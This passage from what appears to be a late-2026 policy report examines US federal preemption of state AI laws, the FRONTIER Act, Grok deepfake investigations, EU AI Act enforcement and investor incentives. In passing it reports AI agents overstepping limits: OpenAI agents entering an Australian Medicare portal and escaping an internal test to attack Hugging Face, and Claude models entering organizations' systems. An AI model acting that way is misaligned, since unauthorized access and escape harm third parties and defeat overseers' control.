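In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to block a state AI bill. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back, so the White House may have only delayed it.

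Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and put duties on both developers and the businesses that used their systems. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, that relies mostly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

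The timing suggests that the suits influenced Colorado, probably by making further delay harder, but they were probably not the only reason for the change because the state already had doubts. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order. Colorado gave way before any judge tested the federal government's arguments, so the task force can use them to threaten another state.

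On July 1, after Colorado had already replaced its law, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which said a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a federal law can displace a state law without mentioning it if companies cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. But the FTC Act contains no detailed scheme for AI, so the FTC would have to find a conflict with the Act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC argues that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, though a developer could cite it if a state sues it.

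California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate frontier developers and contain the most ambitious state rules on catastrophic risk, all became law despite the federal pressure. The administration had its clearest successes against a bill in a Republican state and a law that its state's own governor disliked.

### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19.

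| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| Expiry of the restriction | After three years, unless Congress renews it | None | Full text not released |
| Position of the two sponsors | Both supported it | Both supported it | Obernolte had not agreed to the changes |

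The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days.

Heavier duties depend on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed verification organization to keep assessing whether its precautions are adequate. Each violation of these duties can cost a company up to $1 million per day.

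In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

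This exchange could improve safety in some respects. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to report any loss of control of a frontier model. But the bill would bar states from imposing duties on any AI developer in these three areas, while its federal duties would bind only those above the computing threshold, which the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If better methods let a smaller company train a dangerous model with less computing power, the bill would impose no federal duties on that company and would prevent states from imposing their own in these areas.

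State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but the Justice Department could take over from them. Under the rules for verification organizations, a federal suit would block new state suits against the same defendant over the same violations and suspend any already in progress. A state could resume its suit only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A lenient court-approved settlement might therefore end the state's case too.

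The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a longer one would need a written finding and could be challenged in court. Officials could use no other federal power for this purpose, so they could not repeat the Fable 5 export order on these grounds. They could still claim that an export order addressed a different danger.

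Trahan's November outline would turn the federal rules into a minimum. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California gave them three, the July bill would void California's deadline. The November version would keep it and override only state deadlines longer than 15 days. The comparison is harder when a state law requires faster reports but covers fewer incidents, and the outline does not settle who would decide which law is more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte.

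### Suits under general consumer law

The FRONTIER Act would probably still allow most suits under general consumer law, including California's case against OpenAI. The July text expressly lets states enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. A claim that a developer deceived its customers is the least likely to be blocked, because every business has a duty not to deceive.

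Claims that depend on a duty created by a state AI law are more vulnerable to federal preemption. If Congress preempted SB 53, for example, California could not cite a breach of it as an unlawful business practice.

The bill could also complicate injunctions. If a judge ordered a developer to let outside experts inspect its tests, the company could argue that the order imposed a new audit duty, since Section 9 covers state "orders" as well as laws. The state could answer that the judge was only enforcing a general law that the bill protects. The state has the better argument, but the dispute could still delay the remedy by months or years. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the earlier draft would lead to this kind of litigation, predicting that industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

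### The arguments for one standard and for state authority

The case for national rules is strongest for catastrophic risk, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers every state. Some defenders of state power accept this. At a debate on December 1, Fiefia said the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division on November 22 (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

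Companies also object to the cost of conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. He said smaller businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult. There is also the democratic objection that California's rules can affect people elsewhere who never voted for its legislature, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

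CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to infer what three laws on catastrophic risk cost a handful of companies that spend billions on computing.

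Opponents of preemption argue partly that, if a new danger appeared, states would have to wait for Congress, which has been slow to act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

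State authority also protects against a federal regulator that depends on developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules, license the verification organizations and issue emergency orders. If the department became lenient, states could still enforce their own stricter laws. A federal minimum preserves most of this protection, but it also leaves in place much of the variation between state laws that companies want Congress to remove.

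### Political spending and the midterms

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of this question in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports light national regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, supports stricter rules. The table uses totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

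| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates had safe seats. According to The Intercept's analysis of election filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5% of direct spending by AI committees went to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million (42%) concerned one Democrat, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law.

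Bores lost his primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, so money alone does not explain the result. The race could still frighten other legislators, who might not want to attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising even if an ally offered to match the spending.

According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the industry's largest general-election expenditure was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

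AI mattered to many voters, but it did not decide the election by itself. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that 56% in the same poll called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. CBS News (2026) described the vote as a referendum on Trump, driven partly by discontent with the economy.

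Much of the hostility was toward data centers rather than AI models. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the August survey it describes, 65% of adults opposed a data center in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents cited environmental concerns and 13% cited distrust of AI or the industry. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction, without changing how developers test their models.

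The results still make broad preemption less likely. Democrats will control both houses from January, although 41 senators can usually block a bill and Trump can veto one. None of the three speakers at the December 1 debate was confident that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general can sue developers under existing consumer law without waiting for Congress. Those in Texas and Ohio will face a choice much like the one California's attorney general faced, because many data centers are being built in both states.

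## Regulators outside the United States

The new attorneys general in Texas and Ohio would be suing companies that invest in their own states. Most foreign regulators have less benefit to lose by acting (B in the first section's notation), because no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in their country. They should therefore enforce more readily. But the burden of acting (C) can be greater for them, because the US government defends American technology companies abroad.

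### Grok's sexualized images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into Musk's social network X and also has its own website and app. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images on X between December 29 and January 8, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. That is about 190 a minute. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Neither figure is a count of images that a court has found illegal.

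Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, reacted within days, contacting X on January 5, giving it until January 9 to explain itself, and opening a formal investigation on January 12 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms, ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*). The Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

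Three Asian governments skipped the investigation and blocked Grok.

| Country | Block began | Access returned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 | 22 days |
| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | 12 days |
| Philippines | January 16 | January 21 | 5 days |

Malaysia restored access after X announced extra safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove particular tools.

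xAI made its first change on January 9, the day of Ofcom's deadline, when it stopped Grok's account on X from generating images for users who did not pay. Anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. On January 14, xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.

The dates are consistent with foreign pressure having worked, but they cannot show which pressure mattered. By January 14, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer had raised the possibility of banning X in the UK. California's attorney general also announced an investigation that day, and news organizations worldwide were covering the scandal.

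The changes were also incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. The article did not make clear who had tested Grok, or when.

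### A social network under investigation

Ofcom and the Commission investigated X as a social network because neither had clear authority over xAI as the model's developer. Ofcom determined on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that interact with only one user at a time.

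The European Commission had a similar problem. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok in January, because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force. The Commission therefore acted through Grok's integration into X. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

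X's own risk reports give the Commission a good starting point. The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok even if X were to call it a separate service, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it.

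That argument can succeed only while the chatbot is attached to a platform the DSA already covers. The Commission has since partly closed this gap by designating ChatGPT itself for the DSA's stricter duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

### Where the Grok cases stand

None of these authorities is known to have fined X or xAI over the images by early December 2026.

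| Authority | Latest known step | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Narrowed its case on October 14 | No provisional decision |
| European Commission | Investigation open since January 26 | No decision |
| Paris prosecutors | Handed the case to investigating judges in May | No trial |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Published findings in June | Found a breach of privacy law |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on November 23 | No ruling |

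Canada is the only one of the five with a finding against Grok, but its privacy commissioner cannot impose fines under the main federal privacy law for businesses.

Ofcom has much stronger powers. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. But it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond, and it had not issued one nine months after opening the case.

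Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem at once, and Ofcom dropped this part of the inquiry without deciding whether X had broken its duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom said that a narrower case would move faster. The remaining investigation covers illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, so it still covers the central complaint about Grok.

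The Commission also tends to accept improvements instead of punishing past conduct. In late 2026 it closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes such as easier reporting of illegal content, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Users benefit from a quick fix, but this approach deters little, because a company that expects no penalty if it stops when caught can keep whatever it gained beforehand.

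The French case puts individuals at legal risk. Paris prosecutors first investigated alleged abuse of algorithms, then added suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes. Musk, who has called the original investigation politically motivated, ignored a summons for April 20. Prosecutors then asked investigating judges to place him, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If they fail to appear, the judges can issue warrants that have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. As long as Musk stays out of France, French authorities would need another country's help to bring him to court.

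Even when regulators impose a large fine, they may wait years for the money. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026):

20 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 0.4%

Companies do not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, so the low share paid so far reflects unfinished court cases at least as much as leniency, and the final share could be much higher. Ireland also complicates the theory about foreign regulators, because its regulator fined these companies even though they bring the country jobs and a great deal of tax revenue.

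The same regulator got a faster result without a fine. Gerke reported in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that in November 2026 X suspended the use of some third-party data to train Grok, within weeks of the regulator raising concerns. This is modest evidence of restraint, because giving up one source of data is a much smaller concession than withdrawing a product, but it did affect how xAI trains its model.

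The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have sued the companies behind Grok, accusing them of presenting it as safe when it was not, much as California accuses OpenAI. Foreign authorities acted sooner, Ofcom by ten months, but neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision when the two states sued.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

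### Grok at the Pentagon

On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon had given xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In February, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon's timing is weaker evidence of under-enforcement than it seems, because the Pentagon does not enforce consumer or child-protection law, and a chatbot that edits photographs irresponsibly might still summarize intelligence reports well. But the scandal did raise the question of whether xAI tests its products properly, which should matter to a military customer. According to news reports cited by Vergnolle, xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the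 last quarter of that year.

Within a few weeks, the Pentagon both expanded its use of a model whose developer had failed to stop serious misuse and blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two restrictions. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about whether a developer accepted its terms than about the developer's safety record with the public.

### What the EU can do to a model developer

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had direct powers over general-purpose AI models, which it lacked when the Grok scandal began. Its AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and can evaluate a model itself. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations,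 a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be:

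0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

This is more than the $5 billion Facebook paid the FTC in 2019, but Facebook's penalty equaled about 33 days of its revenue, while the AI Act's maximum equals only about 11 days of a company's revenue.

Basing fines on the previous year's turnover also favors companies that are growing quickly. Three percent of OpenAI's reported annualized revenue would be about $2.1 billion, but a fine imposed in 2026 would be based on its 2025 revenue, which was much smaller.

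The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn is therefore the more serious threat. Like the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, such an order would cost the developer sales for as long as it lasted. But the Commission must normally request information and evaluate the model first.

The Commission has made no known formal decision against a general-purpose model developer under these powers. Four months is a short time by its standards, since its first DSA fine against X followed a two-year investigation. The information requests it has announced since August use the older DSA. On December 2 it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to prevent the spread of "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that such requests can lead to investigations but do not mean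 a company has broken the law.

The requests coincided with a new AI Act ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without consent. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. People and organizations can complain to these regulators or go directly to court, which matters if officials are reluctant to act.

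Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against Grok. Her criticism is reasonable for X, but the ban also applies to the standalone Grok website and app, which the Commission's case against X may not cover, and it puts the duty on the company that makes the tool.

The Digital Omnibus, the law that added this ban to the AI Act, also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028.

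### American threats and measures

Vergnolle writes that the Trump administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators, through both threats and actual measures, to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

| Date | American action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory | Threat |
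| December 16, 2025 | The US trade representative named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, as possible targets of fees or restrictions | Threat |
| December 23, 2025 | The State Department barred five Europeans from the United States | Measure |
| January 2026 | Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for sanctions on the UK if it banned X | Threat by one legislator |
| September 24, 2026 | The Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's court challenge to an EU fine | Measure |

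The five people barred in December 2025 included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center produced the estimate of Grok's images that Virginia now cites in court.

The September application arose from a €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, partly because the platform's blue checkmarks misled users. The Justice Department accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. It was the second time in three months that the department had intervened to defend one of Musk's companies. In July it had moved to join a civil rights lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI data center. In both cases, a government used its lawyers to help a company it values against others who were trying to enforce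 the law, which goes beyond the failure to act that the pessimist's argument mostly describes.

A Commission spokesperson said the court case would change nothing. Some of the Commission's actions support his claim. The Commission fined X after Trump's August threat and opened the Grok investigation a month after the visa bans. The EU then banned a category of AI tools because of outrage over an American product.

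The record of fines looks more favorable to American companies. The Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of DSA violations but had fined only three companies, inSüdthüringen reported in December 2026:

- AliExpress, €550 million
- Temu, €200 million
- X, €120 million

The two Chinese shopping platforms account for 86% of the total fined, as one would expect if the Commission feared Washington, but three fines are too few to show a pattern, and the violations differed. If American pressure were the main cause of delay, cases against companies that Washington has no reason to protect should move much faster, but those against TikTok and large pornography sites have also lasted for years. The Commission says it works slowly because its decisions must survive in court. X's challenge to its fine makes that explanation more believable.

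The Commission has also continued its ordinary dealings with X. In July 2026 it approved the company's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The approval could be a sign of caution or simply the normal next step after a fine.

European companies and governments had themselves asked for a delay to the AI Act, so there is even less reason to credit Washington with it. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also asked for one. In addition, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

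The EU's choice of what to postpone also suggests that domestic demand was enough to explain the delay, although American pressure may have made it easier to agree on. The postponed high-risk duties affect thousands of European companies that build or use AI systems. The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, so an EU giving in to Washington would have had the most reason to delay those. In January, heise noted that the Commission had proposed postponing rules for general-purpose systems too, but the Commission's enforcement powers over the models began in August as planned.

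The UK's decision not to block X after Luna threatened sanctions is harder to interpret. X announced its new restrictions a few days after the threat, and Ofcom would have needed to persuade a court that a block was proportionate. The outcome would have been the same whether British officials feared American retaliation or thought the case for a ban had weakened.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

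Australia had a direct grievance against OpenAI. In June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the government late, and a parliamentary hearing took up the matter in October. Australia is not known to have imposed any penalty.

The law may explain this better than favoritism does. Australia's data-breach rules require the organization that holds personal information to report a serious breach. The agency running the portal would therefore have had to report this one, and OpenAI, whose agents entered the portal, may have had no legal deadline for doing so. A prosecutor would also face the same problem of proving intent as under American hacking law, because the Australian offense of unauthorized access to restricted data requires that the defendant meant to cause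 the access and knew it was unauthorized.

The Australian government also has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In December 2025 the company signed a memorandum of understanding with NextDC, an Australian data-center operator, for a campus in Sydney worth about A$7 billion. The government is not a party to the agreement, but governments compete for this kind of investment. There is no public evidence that the agreement affected the response to the Medicare incident.

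California has gone further than Australia by suing OpenAI, even though the company is based in the state and California has far more to lose. The lawsuit cites unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. This may refer to the Medicare portal intrusion, for which Australia is not known to have penalized OpenAI.

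## Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors can influence a model before it is trained because they pay for the chips and staff the developer needs, whereas foreign regulators mostly act on models that already exist. Investors could make their money conditional on safety or demand faster growth. Their choice depends on what they gain from speed and how much of an accident's cost they would bear.

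### The return on speed

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, published when the company filed to sell shares in October 2026. Older models lose value quickly. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best commercial ones by only about four months.

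As of September 30, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. Its run rate at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*.

895.4 ÷ 81 ≈ 11 years of revenue

Anthropic may still be able to pay, because the payments are spread over many years and its revenue is growing. But much of the spending is fixed, so if a model is late, the company still has to pay for computers without the income they were meant to produce. Computing costs can already determine whether Anthropic makes a profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to computing capacity that the company rented for short periods.

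An accident could cost investors money through damages, lost customers or an order like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does.

In an invented example, a developer is worth $1.5 trillion. An early release would raise its value by 5%, or $75 billion, but brings a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupts the developer and costs other companies $10 trillion. An investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else would calculate:

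Expected gain: 0.99 × $750 million ≈ $743 million

Expected loss: 0.01 × $15 billion = $150 million

She has a net gain of $593 million and favors the release. She pays none of the expected $100 billion cost to other companies, which is more than the developer's entire gain.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Investors have used funding conditions to change a frontier developer's legal structure, though not to slow it down. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later moved its business into a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, and it could cut its contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

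To meet these conditions, OpenAI in practice needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated as a nonprofit, and California, where it had its headquarters. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to stop a transfer that breaks this rule. The investors' deadlines strengthened the attorneys general's position, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring long enough to cost OpenAI billions of dollars in funding.

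OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the offices of the Delaware and California attorneys general. On October 28, 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, announced a memorandum of understanding with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received about 27%.

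| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation can order precautions, including a halt to a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow |
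| Separate directors | The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on its board; within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, must be off that board |
| Notice | OpenAI tells the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance |
| Location | OpenAI stays in California |

The two attorneys general can enforce these terms in court, and the Foundation can dismiss directors who ignore them. Almost no one else can enforce them. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of an unlisted company sue over that balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, and it gives users and accident victims no right to do so. At the $852 billion valuation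 OpenAI reached in March 2026, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion.

Safety is part of the nonprofit's mission, so officials who insisted on the Foundation's control and on the safety rules were asking OpenAI to comply with charity law. Most of the terms are therefore not leverage in the strict sense. The promise to stay in California, however, protects the state's jobs and tax revenue rather than the charity's mission, which it could pursue just as well from Nevada. Bonta's power to object thus produced both written safety duties and an economic benefit for his state.

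Critics doubted that the duties would matter. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Requiring a second director who is not on the company's board reduces this overlap only slightly.

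The attorneys general still got more than OpenAI first offered, since its original plan would have left the nonprofit without control. But the agreements did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face less than nine months later. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the agents escaped from an internal test. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The committee is not known to have ordered the halt. California's later suit over the agents rests on general business and nuisance law.

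### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its own shares, not counting developers owned by larger listed companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of the prospectus published before pricing. The company sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and existing holders sold the rest.

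980 million × $83 ≈ $81.3 billion

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that trading began on Nasdaq the next day and that the offering was the largest on record. Rzeczpospolita reported that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately.

Anthropic told investors that its success relies largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic apparently considers necessary to keep up with rivals.

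In its warnings about agents, Anthropic wrote that its models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intentions, and that the company could be sued over harm the models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

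Including that example helps protect Anthropic from shareholder claims. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had described misuse of user data as only a possibility when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic's shareholders could have made the same argument if the company had presented intrusions by its models as purely hypothetical after Claude had entered three organizations' systems.

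### Disclosure rules and securities suits

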